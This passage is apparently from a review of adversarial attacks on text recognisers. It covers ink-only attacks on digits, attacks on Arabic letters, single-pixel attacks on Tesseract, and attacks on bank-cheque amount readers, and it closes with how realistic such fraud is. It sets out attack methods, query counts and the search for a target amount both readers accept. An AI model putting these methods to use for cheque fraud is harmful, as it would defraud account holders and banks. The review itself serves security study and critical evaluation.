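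Comparing attacks fairly is harder when their steps take different amounts of computation. A gradient attack runs the network forwards to get an answer and then backwards to get the gradient, while Sparse-RS only runs it forwards. The *σ-zero* experiments therefore allow Sparse-RS twice as many steps and count both forward and backward runs as queries.

### Changing only the ink

Flipping few pixels is one way to keep an attack inconspicuous. Another is to leave the paper alone. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial ink*, designed an attack on grey-scale digits that can alter only pixels that already contain some ink. If xᵢ is the amount of ink at pixel i, from 0 for blank paper to 1 for solid ink, the change Δxᵢ has to satisfy

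|Δxᵢ| ≤ ε xᵢ.

With ε = 0.25, a pixel at 0.8 can move between 0.6 and 1, and a faint one at 0.2 can move between 0.15 and 0.25. A blank pixel must stay at 0. Beerens and Higham argue that the result looks natural because a blotchy pen or uneven pressure could have caused it.

The first version of the attack minimised ε. This limits the largest relative change to a pixel but not the number of pixels that change by that much, so large areas of the strokes turned visibly grey. The second version also left the paper blank but minimised the L2 distance instead, which made the changes less obvious. Neither version tries to limit the number of changed pixels (the L0 distance), so both may alter every pixel in a stroke.

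In each round, the attack calculates how strongly every pixel affects each digit's score, finds the smallest change that should give a chosen wrong digit the highest score, and makes a tenth of that change. Beerens and Higham used 30 rounds. To find the easiest error for each image, they tried all nine wrong digits and kept the one that needed the smallest change. They did this for 1,000 images, both with the ink rule and with an attack that could change any pixel. The table gives the most common results for five of the digits.

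| True digit | Easiest errors, any pixel | Easiest errors, ink only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (42%), 7 (28%) | 2 and 8 (19% each), 3 (18%) |
| 3 | 5 (57%), 2 (19%) | 5 (48%), 2 (14%) |
| 4 | 9 (64%), 7 (15%) | 9 (36%), 8 (25%) |
| 6 | 5 (52%), 2 (22%) | 5 (39%), 4 (29%) |
| 9 | 7 (42%), 4 (23%) | 4 (63%), 7 (24%) |

The ink rule mostly favours errors that involve removing ink, because solid strokes can only get lighter. A "9" without the top of its loop resembles one common way of writing "4", and the share of nines for which "4" was the easiest error rose from 23% to 63%. Turning a "4" into a "9" needs extra ink to close the loop, and the share of fours for which "9" was the easiest error fell from 64% to 36%. A "1" has little ink to remove, so no single error stood out. Some other results are harder to explain by shape. The easiest error for 29% of the sixes was "4", although a person would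 not turn a "6" into a "4" by fading parts of it.

Beerens and Higham also compared two small networks with 97% accuracy and a convolutional network with 99%. When the attack could alter any pixel, it needed larger changes to fool the convolutional network. Under the ink rule, most images were equally vulnerable on all three networks, and the convolutional network was more resistant only on the most difficult ones. As in the SCAR experiments, higher accuracy on ordinary digits added little robustness.

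They also tested whether an image's condition number, which measures how strongly the network's output can respond to a small change in the input, could predict how easy the image would be to attack. Images with a higher condition number tended to need smaller changes, but the correlation was weak, at −0.52 for the unrestricted attack and about −0.34 for the ink attacks. The measure would therefore not reliably identify vulnerable digits.

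An attacker does not need to know the network's parameters. Beerens and Higham estimated each pixel's effect by changing it by 0.001 and observing the scores, and got essentially the same results. On an MNIST digit this takes 785 queries a round, including one for the unaltered image, or 23,550 over 30 rounds. Under the ink rule, the attacker could skip the blank pixels, which would reduce the total to 4,530 for a digit with 150 inked pixels.

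An ordinary image file has 256 levels of grey, about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 would disappear when the attacker saved the image. The attacker would have to use larger steps, which give a rougher estimate.

Binarisation is a bigger obstacle because it undoes any fading short of the cut-off and erases any pixel faded past it. Beerens and Higham leave tests on monochrome text to future work, so for now their results apply mainly to recognisers that receive greyscale images.

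### Arabic and Farsi letters

Most of this evidence comes from MNIST, which has simple characters and only ten classes. In *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026) tested Arabic script, in which many letters differ only in the number or position of their dots. They used AHCD, which contains 16,800 Arabic letters at 32 × 32 pixels, and IFHCDB, which contains Farsi characters and digits at 77 × 95 pixels. From IFHCDB, they kept only the characters that Arabic also uses.

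They attacked four compact networks designed for phones and other small devices, each with 1.2 to 2.5 million parameters. Their most successful attack was Pixle, which Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini introduced in *Pixle* (2022). It rearranges a small number of the image's pixels, so it adds no new shades. On a black-and-white image, swapping a black pixel with a white one would be the same as one of ECoBA's pairs of flips.

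El Khayati and colleagues compared Pixle with Square, an attack that alters square patches of the image, and with Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel without any search. The table gives the success rates.

| Collection and network | Accuracy before attack | Pixle | Square | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFHCDB, MobileNet | 98.08% | 99.98% | 75.67% | 71.49% |
| IFHCDB, SqueezeNet | 95.01% | 100% | 56.00% | 52.24% |
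| IFHCDB, ShuffleNet | 97.82% | 100% | 74.57% | 70.60% |
| IFHCDB, MnasNet | 91.97% | 94.11% | 89.56% | 73.47% |
| AHCD, MobileNet | 94.91% | 99.78% | 96.27% | 96.27% |
| AHCD, SqueezeNet | 95.00% | 11.44% | 94.01% | 92.07% |
| AHCD, ShuffleNet | 95.15% | 99.47% | 96.28% | 96.28% |
| AHCD, MnasNet | 86.13% | 99.93% | 96.75% | 89.73% |

Pixle succeeded on 94% to 100% of images in seven of the eight cases, but on only 11.44% in the eighth, SqueezeNet on AHCD. El Khayati and colleagues suggest that SqueezeNet may generalise better on that kind of data, and call for more research into such exceptions. However, random noise made the same network misread 92% of the same letters, so it was hardly robust. Pixle's search may have failed for some reason specific to that run, or the noise may have altered the images much more than Pixle did.

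The changes may have been large, because random noise alone caused errors on 52% to 96% of the letters. Faint random noise usually does little harm to a well-trained recogniser, since its effects on different pixels tend to cancel out. On AHCD, the Square attack did no better than noise against two of the networks, even though it searches for harmful changes.

Noise and the Square attack probably pushed almost every image towards the same letter. Arabic has 28 basic letters, so if the 3,360 test images in AHCD include 120 of each, a network that always gave the same answer would get 120 right, or 3.57%. ShuffleNet's accuracy under noise was exactly 3.57%. MobileNet's was 3.54%, or 119 images, and both networks also scored 3.54% under Square. Pixle reduced MobileNet's accuracy to 0.21%, well below the level of a constant answer, as one would expect of an attack that finds a specific error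 for each image.

This could mean that the noise was strong enough to hide the letters, or that these networks, which learned from clean images, fail on any speckled background, even one that a person could easily read through. El Khayati and colleagues write that the attacks preserved the structure of the characters and were almost imperceptible, but they report no test with human readers. They also don't report how strong the noise was, how many pixels Pixle moved or how many queries it made. Their results are good evidence that compact networks for Arabic script are fragile, but they don't show that changing a few pixels is enough, as the SCAR experiments do for digits.

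El Khayati and colleagues also tested an attacker who cannot query the recogniser. They made altered images with white-box attacks on another network, EfficientNet, and tested the four compact networks on them. These attacks spread small changes across the whole image. On IFHCDB, MobileNet still recognised about 85% of the altered letters correctly, while MnasNet recognised only 4%. The success of such an attack would therefore depend heavily on which network the system used.

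## Printed words and single-pixel errors

Balkanski and colleagues tested attacks on Tesseract 4.1.1 using 100 printed English words. For about half of them, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract read a different English word. One might have expected printed text to be harder to attack than handwriting, because every "e" in a printed font has the same shape.

The test images showed four-letter dictionary words in black 15-point Arial on a white background, with ten white pixels of padding on every side. Tesseract read 96.5% of 1,000 such images correctly, with an average confidence of 0.906 on those it got right. The 100 words to attack were chosen at random from the ones it read correctly. The limit on flipped pixels followed the same rule as before, so a word with 200 black pixels would allow ten flips.

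Each attack could flip only pixels inside the word's bounding box or within three pixels of it. Without this limit, Vanilla-SCAR would have wasted queries on the blank margin, and SCAR's edge rule would have looked better than it is.

### Only dictionary words counted

Balkanski and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract returned another word from the dictionary, because they wanted errors that change the meaning. If Tesseract read an altered "one" as "oe" or ":one", or found no word at all, they counted a failure.

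Such errors are also harder to catch, because a dictionary would flag "oe" but accept "fail". In *Towards Irreversible Attack*, Li, Dai and colleagues study recognisers that read signs and other text in photographs. They note that existing attacks cause only a few characters to be misread, and that a dictionary or a language model could easily correct the result.

Because of this rule, the success rate understates how often Tesseract misread the altered images. The rule also suits some documents, such as invoices, less well than others. Many of the important strings on an invoice are names, part numbers and amounts, and an attacker can change those without producing a dictionary word.

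A single flip may also be able to change more than half of the words. SCAR keeps the flip that most lowers confidence in the true word. That flip might produce a non-word when flipping a pixel that lowers confidence less would have produced a real one.

### Why SCAR levelled off

SCAR and Vanilla-SCAR both had success rates close to 100% on digits, but not on Tesseract. An appendix lists Tesseract's readings of the 100 words after SCAR had finished. Tesseract still read 24 of them correctly, so SCAR's success rate was 76%.

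Balkanski and colleagues suggest that the dictionary is responsible. Any wrong digit is a valid label, but most strings of letters are not words, so an attack may have to change several letters to produce a word. This explanation fits SCAR's failure to change abbreviations such as "educ" and "ency". It doesn't fit SCAR's failure to change "game", which is one letter away from "came", "fame", "name", "same" and "gate", or "dare", which is one letter away from "care" and "date".

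A second likely reason is that SCAR's search doesn't use the dictionary. It lowers the confidence in "game" without targeting any particular word, so it may produce several non-words until it reaches its limit on pixel flips or Tesseract rejects the image as too noisy.

Pointwise had the highest success rate on Tesseract, although it had trailed SCAR on digits. Balkanski and colleagues don't explain this, but the design of Pointwise is a plausible reason. If Pointwise starts removing its random noise only after the image is misread as a dictionary word, it has already met the hardest condition, whereas SCAR has to reach a dictionary word along a single greedy path. An attacker could give SCAR a similar advantage by running its targeted version once for each similar-looking word, but this would take more queries.

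### What the words turned into

The other 76 words can be sorted by how many letters one must replace, remove or add to turn the original into Tesseract's reading.

| Change | Number of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One letter replaced | 34 | lone → tone, hail → fail, bide → hide |
| One letter lost | 16 | pipe → pie, show → how, blur → bur |
| One letter added | 7 | herb → herbs, pith → pithy, pres → press |
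| Two such changes | 19 | yarn → yam, deep → sleep, tout → foul |
| None | 24 | game, soft, okay |

No word needed more than two changes. Many replacements involve letters with similar shapes. In Arial, "l" is a plain vertical bar, and a black pixel on its side looks like the start of a crossbar. SCAR turned "lone" into "tone", "loge" into "toge", and "lags" and "lain" into words beginning with "f". An "h" with a shorter stem resembles an "n", so "hays" became "nays" and "hick" became "nick". A "b" with a gap at the bottom resembles an "h", so "bide" became "hide" and "boot" became "hoot". In "yarn", closing the gap between "r" and "n" makes an "m".

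OCR systems make some of these mistakes without any attack. *Artificial Eye for the Blind* (2023) compared Tesseract with EasyOCR on 1,000 clean images of random words. EasyOCR sometimes read "h" as "n" and "f" as "t", and Tesseract sometimes read "t" as "r". A flipped pixel may therefore push the recogniser into an error it was already close to making.

Some errors involve letters that don't look much alike. Changing a few pixels made Tesseract read the "k" in "kept" as an "s", and the first "s" in "saga" as a "g". Tesseract may be relying on features of these letters that a person would not use.

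The first letter was the most vulnerable, accounting for 19 of the 34 replacements and 8 of the 16 losses, about twice what one would expect if all four positions were equally likely. This may have more to do with English than with Tesseract, because many short words differ only in their first letter, such as "hail", "fail", "mail" and "nail". An attack that has to produce a real word will often produce one that differs from the original only in its first letter.

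### How a few pixels add or remove a letter

An attack on a digit classifier can only change one digit into another, because the classifier returns exactly one label. Tesseract returns a string, so an attack can also add or remove a letter, as at least 23 of the 76 successful attacks did.

The decoding method, CTC, makes this easier. Like "hello", "tell" needs a blank between its two l's. If a flipped pixel makes "l" more probable than the blank at that point, the two letters merge and the output is "tel", the error observed here. The change from "pres" to "press" could have the opposite cause, a blank that appears partway through the "s" and splits it in two. Tesseract uses beam search, so the actual result depends on several positions rather than one.

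The extra "s" in "herbs" and "twins" is harder to explain because a few pixel flips cannot draw an "s". The recogniser also assigns probabilities to characters at positions just after the last letter, so a small mark there might be enough to make it output an "s". Tesseract can also add characters when reading clean images. McClelland (2022), in *Incorrect OCR of 4-digit number*, reports that it read a sharp image of "1552" as "15562".

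### Abbreviations and rare words

At least nine of the 100 original words taken from the dictionary are abbreviations: "bldg", "sqrt", "ecol", "educ", "ency", "pres", "comp", "elev" and "biog". SCAR changed seven of them. Excluding these nine, it changed 69 of 91 words, which is still 76%.

Odd dictionary entries matter more among the outputs. Five of the successful attacks produced "tel", "ed", "toge", "mots" or "ween", which a stricter dictionary might leave out. Removing them would reduce the success rate to 71%, but that figure is probably too low, because SCAR stops as soon as it reaches an accepted word. With a stricter dictionary, it would have continued and might have turned "tell" into "fell" instead.

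### Small type

The type in these images was probably much smaller than the size Tesseract reads best. Balkanski and colleagues give the font size in points but not the resolution. If one point was one pixel, as in many drawing programs, a capital letter in 15-point Arial was about 11 pixels tall, a lower-case "x" was about 8, and most strokes were one or two pixels wide. The word "lone" would have measured roughly 28 by 11 pixels.

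*Using Tesseract*, an online guide, recommends text with an "x" 20 to 30 pixels tall and strokes at least two pixels wide. Willus Dotkom (2018), in *Optimal image resolution (dpi/ppi) for Tesseract 4.0.0 and eng.traineddata?*, tested this with the text of the US Declaration of Independence. Tesseract 4.0.0 read it in six fonts, three sizes and many resolutions, more than two million letters in total. The error rate depended mostly on the height of capital letters in pixels, whatever the point size or resolution. According to McClelland, the errors in these tests fell to zero when capitals were 30 to 33 pixels tall.

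At 33 pixels, letters would be three times as tall as in the estimate above, and each would cover about nine times as many pixels. A crossbar stub that takes one pixel flip in the small type would take about nine. It would be the same size relative to the letter, so a reader would be no more likely to notice it, but the attack would no longer be a single-pixel error. The finding that one pixel is enough therefore depends on the small type as well as on Tesseract.

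Tesseract's own scaling may add to the effect. If it enlarges a small line of text threefold, one flipped pixel becomes a mark about three pixels wide and tall.

### One font and single words

The experiment used only Arial, and fonts differ in how easily a recogniser confuses their letters. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* tested look-alike characters in ten fonts. Tesseract's average accuracy was 88.68%, but it was only 84% to 87% in two sans-serif fonts, Arial Nova and Bahnschrift SemiBold. Letters in such fonts are built from similar geometric parts. Arial is also sans-serif, so it may be easier to attack than a typical book font. However, accuracy was even lower, at 81.58%, in OCR Extended, a font designed for OCR, so predicting the result for one font from another would be risky.

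Short words are also easier to attack. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023), in which people judged altered words, set a higher minimum word length because an altered short word more often matches another word. A reader who sees only "ban" cannot know that it was once "man". Usually few or no words differ from an eight-letter word by just one letter, so an attack that must produce a dictionary word should succeed less often.

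A surrounding sentence would help in checking the output. "Fail damaged the roof" looks wrong to a person, and a language model could flag it. The surrounding text could also affect the attack. Song and Shmatikov, who made Tesseract read chosen words as their opposites, point out that altered letters that fool it in one word may not do so in another, because the network's response to a letter depends on its neighbours. But a full page gives an attacker hundreds of words to choose from, and only one may need to change.

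### Newer tests on printed text

Tesseract has been updated since version 4.1.1, and the Linux distribution Fedora was packaging version 5.5.2 by December 2025 (Fedora, 2025). When Willus Dotkom repeated the clean-text tests in 2023, version 5 was faster than version 4 but seemed equally accurate. Whether flipping one pixel is still enough to make Tesseract misread half the words remains an open question.

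Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, attacked Tesseract, EasyOCR and a transformer-based recogniser called GOT-OCR2. They wanted to stop students from copying assignments into a chatbot by making the text unreadable to OCR but legible to people. The letters were 16 pixels in size, similar to those in the SCAR experiment. The attacks used only the text each system returned.

They limited how much each pixel could change but not how many pixels could change. The table shows the results of their strongest attack, ADBA, on the lines they attacked in nine university assignments. The error rate is the number of characters that must be replaced, removed or added to correct the output, divided by the number of characters in the true text.

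| Largest change to a pixel, out of 255 | Tesseract | EasyOCR | GOT-OCR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.65% | 4.36% | 19.79% |
| 16 | 4.40% | 4.34% | 19.77% |
| 32 | 6.71% | 6.31% | 21.42% |
| 64 | 48.55% | 49.83% | 57.93% |

The attack had little effect until each pixel could change by a quarter of the full range, at which point about half the characters were misread. GOT-OCR2 had a high error rate even at the lowest setting. Salaun and colleagues attribute this to its being designed for whole pages rather than single lines. Another attack, RayS, was much weaker, raising Tesseract's error rate to only 11.33% at the highest setting. The attacks often needed thousands of queries.

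A change of 64 turns black into dark grey and white into light grey. Binarisation with a cut-off at 128 would undo both changes, so Tesseract's errors must have another cause. Web browsers draw letters with grey pixels along their edges, and some of these could have crossed the cut-off, much as in a SCAR attack. Alternatively, Tesseract's recogniser may have received the grey values directly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

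### An attack on the skeletons of formulas

Another attack does limit the number of pixels, but it targets software that reads mathematical formulas. In *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition*, Yoshida, Adami and colleagues (2025) attacked pix2tex, which converts an image of a formula into LaTeX typesetting code.

The attack first finds the box around each character and thins the character to its skeleton, a line one pixel wide. It then searches the skeletons for a fixed number of pixels that change the output most when altered. A skeleton runs along the middle of each stroke, whereas SCAR alters pixels at the edges. Altering a pixel in the middle can cut a thin stroke in two, but may leave a visible hole in a thick one.

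The attack has access only to the LaTeX code, not to confidence values. To measure progress, it compares the code for the original and altered images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when both contain the same symbols in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Any value below 1 counts as a success. This is a much looser standard than requiring a dictionary word, because two pieces of LaTeX code can differ and still produce the same formula.

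Yoshida and colleagues made 40 new formula images, each 50 pixels high, and compared three search areas:

| Search area | Success with 15 pixels | Success with 20 pixels | Success with 25 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| Boxes around characters | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Skeletons | 95% | 98% | 98% |

On 40 images, the skeletons beat the boxes by about three formulas at 15 pixels and tied with them at 20 and 25. The boxes also gave slightly lower similarity scores, which means larger changes by the attack's own measure, although the skeletons left fewer individual characters correct. Most of the improvement seems to come from ignoring the blank paper. Random search chose pixels at least as well as two more elaborate methods.

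They also gave the altered images to ChatGPT, which used GPT-4 at the time, and checked by hand whether the meaning of each formula had changed. ChatGPT got the meaning wrong for 70% of the altered images and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack raised the error rate by 42 percentage points.

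## Handwritten amounts on bank cheques

Unlike a misread word in the Tesseract tests, a misread cheque amount does not have to be in a dictionary. Balkanski and colleagues first attacked amounts written in figures on real cheques, then the commercial software that banks use to read whole cheques.

The figures came from ORAND-CAR-A, a collection of 5,793 images from a Uruguayan bank, each containing two to eight digits. Balkanski and colleagues used 2,009 images for training and chose the ones to attack from the other 3,784. The images are messier than those in MNIST. *An End-to-End Approach for Recognition of Modern and Historical Handwritten Numeral Strings* (2020) describes broken and touching digits, patterned backgrounds, and symbols such as "#" and "$" beside the number. The originals are in colour, so Balkanski and colleagues binarised them first.

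Their recogniser had a convolutional layer followed by three recurrent layers, which pass information along the line in both directions, and used CTC to produce the digits. It reached a precision of 85.7%, which would have won the 2014 competition that used these images. If this means it read 85.7% of amounts without error, and a typical amount has five digits, it read about 97% of digits correctly.

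SCAR and Vanilla-SCAR again needed the fewest pixel flips. Pointwise often succeeded and used few queries, but it changed more pixels. SimBA succeeded on less than 20% of the images, compared with about 40% when it attacked the CNN on single digits.

Balkanski and colleagues attribute SimBA's poor result to the size of the images, about 50,000 pixels, and to SimBA spreading its flips over several digits. Suppose a six-digit amount has 3,000 pixels of ink, or 500 per digit. The limit of one fifth of the average ink per character allows 100 flips for the whole amount. These equal 20% of a digit's ink if they all fall on one digit, but only about 3% if they are spread evenly over all six. SimBA also wastes some flips on the blank paper.

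SimBA accepts these scattered flips because each one lowers the confidence in the whole amount, which is roughly the product of the confidences in its digits. Lowering the confidence in each of six digits from 0.99 to 0.90 reduces the confidence in the amount from 0.94 to 0.53, but the recogniser still reads every digit correctly. If an attack instead lowers the confidence in one correct digit to 0.40 and raises the confidence in a wrong digit in its place to 0.55, the recogniser misreads the amount. SCAR tends to concentrate its flips in this way because it first tests the neighbours of the last flipped pixel, and because flips lower the confidence more in a digit that is already uncertain.

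The success rate counts every wrong amount equally, although some errors change the amount much more than others. For example, the recogniser in the 2020 work on numeral strings read unaltered images of 7630500 as 7030500, an error of 600,000, and 171448 as 121498, an error of 49,950. Misreading only the final digit would have changed either amount by at most nine.

### Two readings of the same amount

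A cheque states its amount in figures, which banks call the courtesy amount, and in words, which they call the legal amount. According to Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, banks go by the words when the two conflict.

The software that Balkanski and colleagues attacked has separate recognisers for the amount in figures and the amount in words. If one reads "401" and the other reads "four hundred one", the amounts match and the software can process the cheque. It flags the cheque if the amounts differ or if either recogniser has low confidence. An attack that changed only the figures to "701" would therefore get the cheque flagged, because the words would still give 401.

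An attacker has to find a wrong amount, t, that both recognisers will accept. If F(x′, t) is the confidence in t from the figures and W(x′, t) is the confidence from the words, the problem is:

maximise F(x′, t) + W(x′, t), subject to L0(x, x′) ≤ k

Both recognisers must also rank t above every other amount, because their confidences in t can have a high sum even when one of them is very low. For example, confidences of 0.95 and 0.05 add up to 1.

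It is hard to find a wrong amount that both the digits and the words can easily be misread as, because digits that look alike often stand for words that don't. A "1" needs only a short extra stroke to look like a "7", but "one" and "seven" have little in common. If separate attacks made each recogniser pick at random from the same ten wrong amounts, the two would agree only one time in ten.

The software also returns scores for only a few of the most probable amounts. On an unaltered cheque, both recognisers often score the true amount so highly that the other amounts have tiny scores or do not appear. Their lists may have no wrong amount in common, which leaves the attacker without a target.

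Balkanski and colleagues dealt with this in two stages. They first used SCAR to reduce each recogniser's confidence in the true amount, so that alternatives became more likely to appear. For each wrong amount, they then took the lower of the two recognisers' confidences, and chose the amount with the highest such value as the common target. They ran the targeted version of SCAR on the figures and the words separately. Suppose the recogniser for figures gives 901 a confidence of 0.30 and 701 a confidence of 0.12, while the recogniser for words gives 901 a confidence of 0.01 and 701 a confidence of 0.10. The lower values are 0.01 for 901 and 0.10 for 701, so the attack targets 701.

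This method produces the amount that is easiest to reach, which may not be the most profitable and could even be lower than the original. The amount rose in all four examples that Balkanski and colleagues show, from $401 to $701, $562 to $862, $72 to $92 and $2 to $3. They do not report how many of the other successful attacks raised the amount.

### Results on commercial software

Balkanski and colleagues licensed software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. They attacked 111 cheques and made both recognisers return the same wrong amount on 19 of them (17.1%).

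This is far below the rates of nearly 100% on single digits, probably in large part because the attack had to fool two recognisers at once. The commercial recognisers may also have been harder to fool individually, and Balkanski and colleagues had limited access to the software and paid a significant price for each query. They report only the combined success rate. Separate rates for the figures and the words would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

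A successful attack counts as high-confidence if each recogniser's confidence in the wrong amount was at least 50%. These cases matter most because the software flags cheques it is unsure about. For the cheque changed from $401 to $701, both confidences were at least 80%. The table gives the averages for the high-confidence successes.

| Part of the cheque | Pixels flipped | Queries |
|---|---|---|
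| Amount in figures | 11.77 | 1,615 |
| Amount in words | 14.85 | 8,757 |
| Total | 26.62 | 10,372 |

The cheque images were 1,000 pixels wide, so 27 flipped pixels are a tiny part of each image. Balkanski and colleagues describe the changes as unnoticeable, again without testing this on human readers.

The amount in words needed only slightly more flips than the amount in figures, but more than five times as many queries. Each flip took about 590 queries in the words and 137 in the figures. The words cover more of the cheque and have more edge pixels, so each full scan takes longer.

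These averages leave out the 92 failures and the successes with lower confidence, so they understate how many queries an attacker needs when it isn't known in advance which attempts will succeed. If each of the 111 attempts had taken 10,372 queries, the total would have been about 1.15 million, or roughly 60,000 for each of the 19 successes.

The number of high-confidence successes is also uncertain. Balkanski and colleagues put it at 76.5% of the successful attacks, but no whole number of cheques out of 19 gives that percentage (14 would be 73.7% and 15 would be 78.9%). Thirteen out of 17 does. The average numbers of flips, 11.77 and 14.85, also suggest 13 cheques, because they equal 153 and 193 flips divided by 13, and neither is possible with 14 or 15 cheques. The high-confidence success rate was therefore probably 13 out of 111, or 11.7%, although it is unclear why the 76.5% seems to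 be based on 17 successes instead of 19.

### When one model reads both amounts

Comparing the two amounts is useful only if the software reads them independently. Choi and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, two general-purpose models that can read a whole cheque at once. The test used 124 cheques whose amounts in figures and words differed, according to the dataset's labels.

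Given the full image, GPT-4.1 returned the same amount for both fields on 12 of these cheques (9.7%) and Claude on 5 (4.0%). A system that checked only whether the two amounts differed would have missed them. On two collections of Indian cheques with mismatched amounts, the rates were between 4% and 6% for both models.

In another test, Choi and colleagues blacked out the figures but still asked the models to read them. GPT-4.1 then gave the same amount for the figures and the words on 71.0% of the 124 cheques, and Claude did so on 52.4%. The models may have inferred the missing figures from the words, although Choi and colleagues caution that agreement alone does not prove this. When they blacked out the words instead, each model's two answers agreed on only about 6% of a wider set of 243 cheques, some of which had only one labelled amount.

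Confidence scores were not a reliable safeguard either. In a separate run on the 243 cheques, GPT-4.1's confidence averaged about 84 out of 100 for the figures and 75 for the words. On the 55 cheques where its two answers wrongly agreed, both averages rose to about 94 or 95. Claude's confidence in the figures fell in such cases, from about 76 to 65.

The results from Choi and colleagues suggest a possible weakness in systems that use one model to read both the words and the figures. An attacker who changed the words might not always need to change the figures as well, because the model could make them match. Reading each field from a separate crop might not solve this. On the 243 cheques, it lowered GPT-4.1's rate of false agreement from 5.3% to 2.9% but hardly changed Claude's. However, Choi and colleagues did not alter any pixels, and both models are now more than a year old.

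### From the experiment to a bank

Balkanski and colleagues, who were all affiliated with the AI-security company Robust Intelligence, call their attack "a powerful method to perform financial fraud". They showed that it works against the recognisers, but it is less certain that it would work against a bank, since they had advantages a criminal would often lack.

Most importantly, the researchers could submit thousands of slightly different images and see the confidence scores each time. Someone depositing a cheque normally learns only whether the bank accepts it, and the bank would probably notice ten thousand deposits of almost the same cheque. A criminal with a copy of the software could avoid this problem, as the researchers did, so secrecy alone isn't complete protection. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues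 surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that every type of attack they considered was possible in some real systems, but researchers often assume more access than attackers usually have.

Banks also check more than the amount. *Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)* (2025) describes systems that extract the signature, date, payee and account details from a cheque, and mentions signature and handwriting recognition as other ways to detect fraud. In a survey of 403 US financial institutions for Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026), respondents recommended image analysis to find alterations, manual reviews, closer monitoring of new accounts, and Positive Pay. With Positive Pay, a business sends its bank a list of the cheques it has written, usually with their numbers and amounts. If the software read a $401 cheque as $701, the amount would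 not match the list, even if both recognisers were highly confident.

A pixel attack also leaves the original amount legible to people. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that this makes ordinary forgery more attractive. A bank employee who compared the payment with the cheque image would see the discrepancy and could reverse the payment sooner, whereas a well-forged cheque shows only the false amount. This argument assumes that someone looks at the image before the money is gone. It is weaker for small increases, which an account holder may not notice, but those are worth less to a criminal.

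### Cheque fraud in practice

Criminals already commit a great deal of cheque fraud without attacking OCR systems. Balkanski and colleagues cite losses of $1.3 billion at US banks in 2018, from a survey by the American Bankers Association. The figure is old, and the association last published the survey in 2020, according to OrboGraph, a cheque-processing company.

More recent US figures mostly count incidents or reports, not losses. In the Federal Reserve's late 2025 survey, 63% of institutions had experienced attempted cheque fraud and 31% had lost money to it. US institutions filed 475,878 suspicious activity reports involving cheques in 2025, down 8.7% from 2024 (Witchey, 2026, *2025 SAR Data Across Payment Systems*). This number may be unreliable because Witchey gives identical totals for two other payment types, which suggests a copying error somewhere in the list.

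*Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud*, by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), gives the most detailed account of methods. It analyses 15,417 reports about cheques stolen from the post, filed between February and August 2023. The reports covered more than $688 million in transactions, including attempts that failed. Criminals had altered the cheque in about 44% of cases, used it to make counterfeits in 26% and signed it fraudulently in 20%. They changed the payee more often than the amount. An attack that affects only the amount would not help a thief whose name is not on the cheque.

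Losses in the UK are much smaller. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts them at £4.1 million in 795 cases in 2025, both the lowest on record. Altered cheques accounted for £1.9 million of the losses and 292 of the cases. The rest were counterfeits or genuine cheques with forged signatures. The report estimates that banks prevented 96% of attempted cheque fraud by value.

None of these sources identifies a criminal who changed pixels to deceive a cheque reader. They also have no separate category for such attacks, so a bank that encountered one might record it as an ordinary alteration or a processing error. Broader reviews give some reason to think such attacks were rare, at least until 2023. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics carried out some of the eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine-learning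 systems it examines, without malice. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) reports that real attackers mostly use simpler methods, which fits the pattern in cheque fraud.

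## Why a few flips can be enough

Flipping seven pixels changes less than 1% of a handwritten digit's image, yet it was usually enough to fool a network that classifies 99% of unaltered digits correctly. How this can happen is easiest to see in a linear classifier, such as the logistic regression model that Balkanski and colleagues attacked alongside their neural networks.

### Margins and gains

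A linear classifier computes a score for each label by multiplying every pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. For an MNIST digit with pixel values x₁ to x₇₈₄, the score is

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄

Each label has its own weights and constant b, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. The margin is the true label's score minus a wrong label's score. Each pixel adds a separate term to the sum, so flipping it changes the margin by a fixed amount, regardless of the other pixels. For linear classifiers, it is simplest to measure a pixel's gain as the fall in this margin rather than in confidence.

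Suppose an image of a "4" has a margin of 1.9 over "9", and the four largest gains are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Flips made | Gain of the last flip | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

After four flips, "9" has the higher score. No three flips could do this, because the three largest gains add up to only 1.6. Flipping the pixels with the largest gains first therefore produces this wrong label in the fewest flips.

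A digit has nine wrong labels, each with its own margin and gains, and the one with the second-highest score doesn't always take the fewest flips to reach. If the margin over "7" is only 1.2 but no pixel has a gain above 0.25 against it, turning the "4" into a "7" takes at least five flips.

A few flips are enough only if some pixels have large gains. If the largest gain in this example were 0.02, the attacker would need at least 95 flips to remove the margin of 1.9. An attack on grey-scale images does not need large gains, because it can change every pixel slightly. If all 784 pixels had a gain of 0.02, shifting each by one eighth of the full range would lower the margin by 784 × 0.02 × 0.125 = 1.96.

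### Gains that change after each flip

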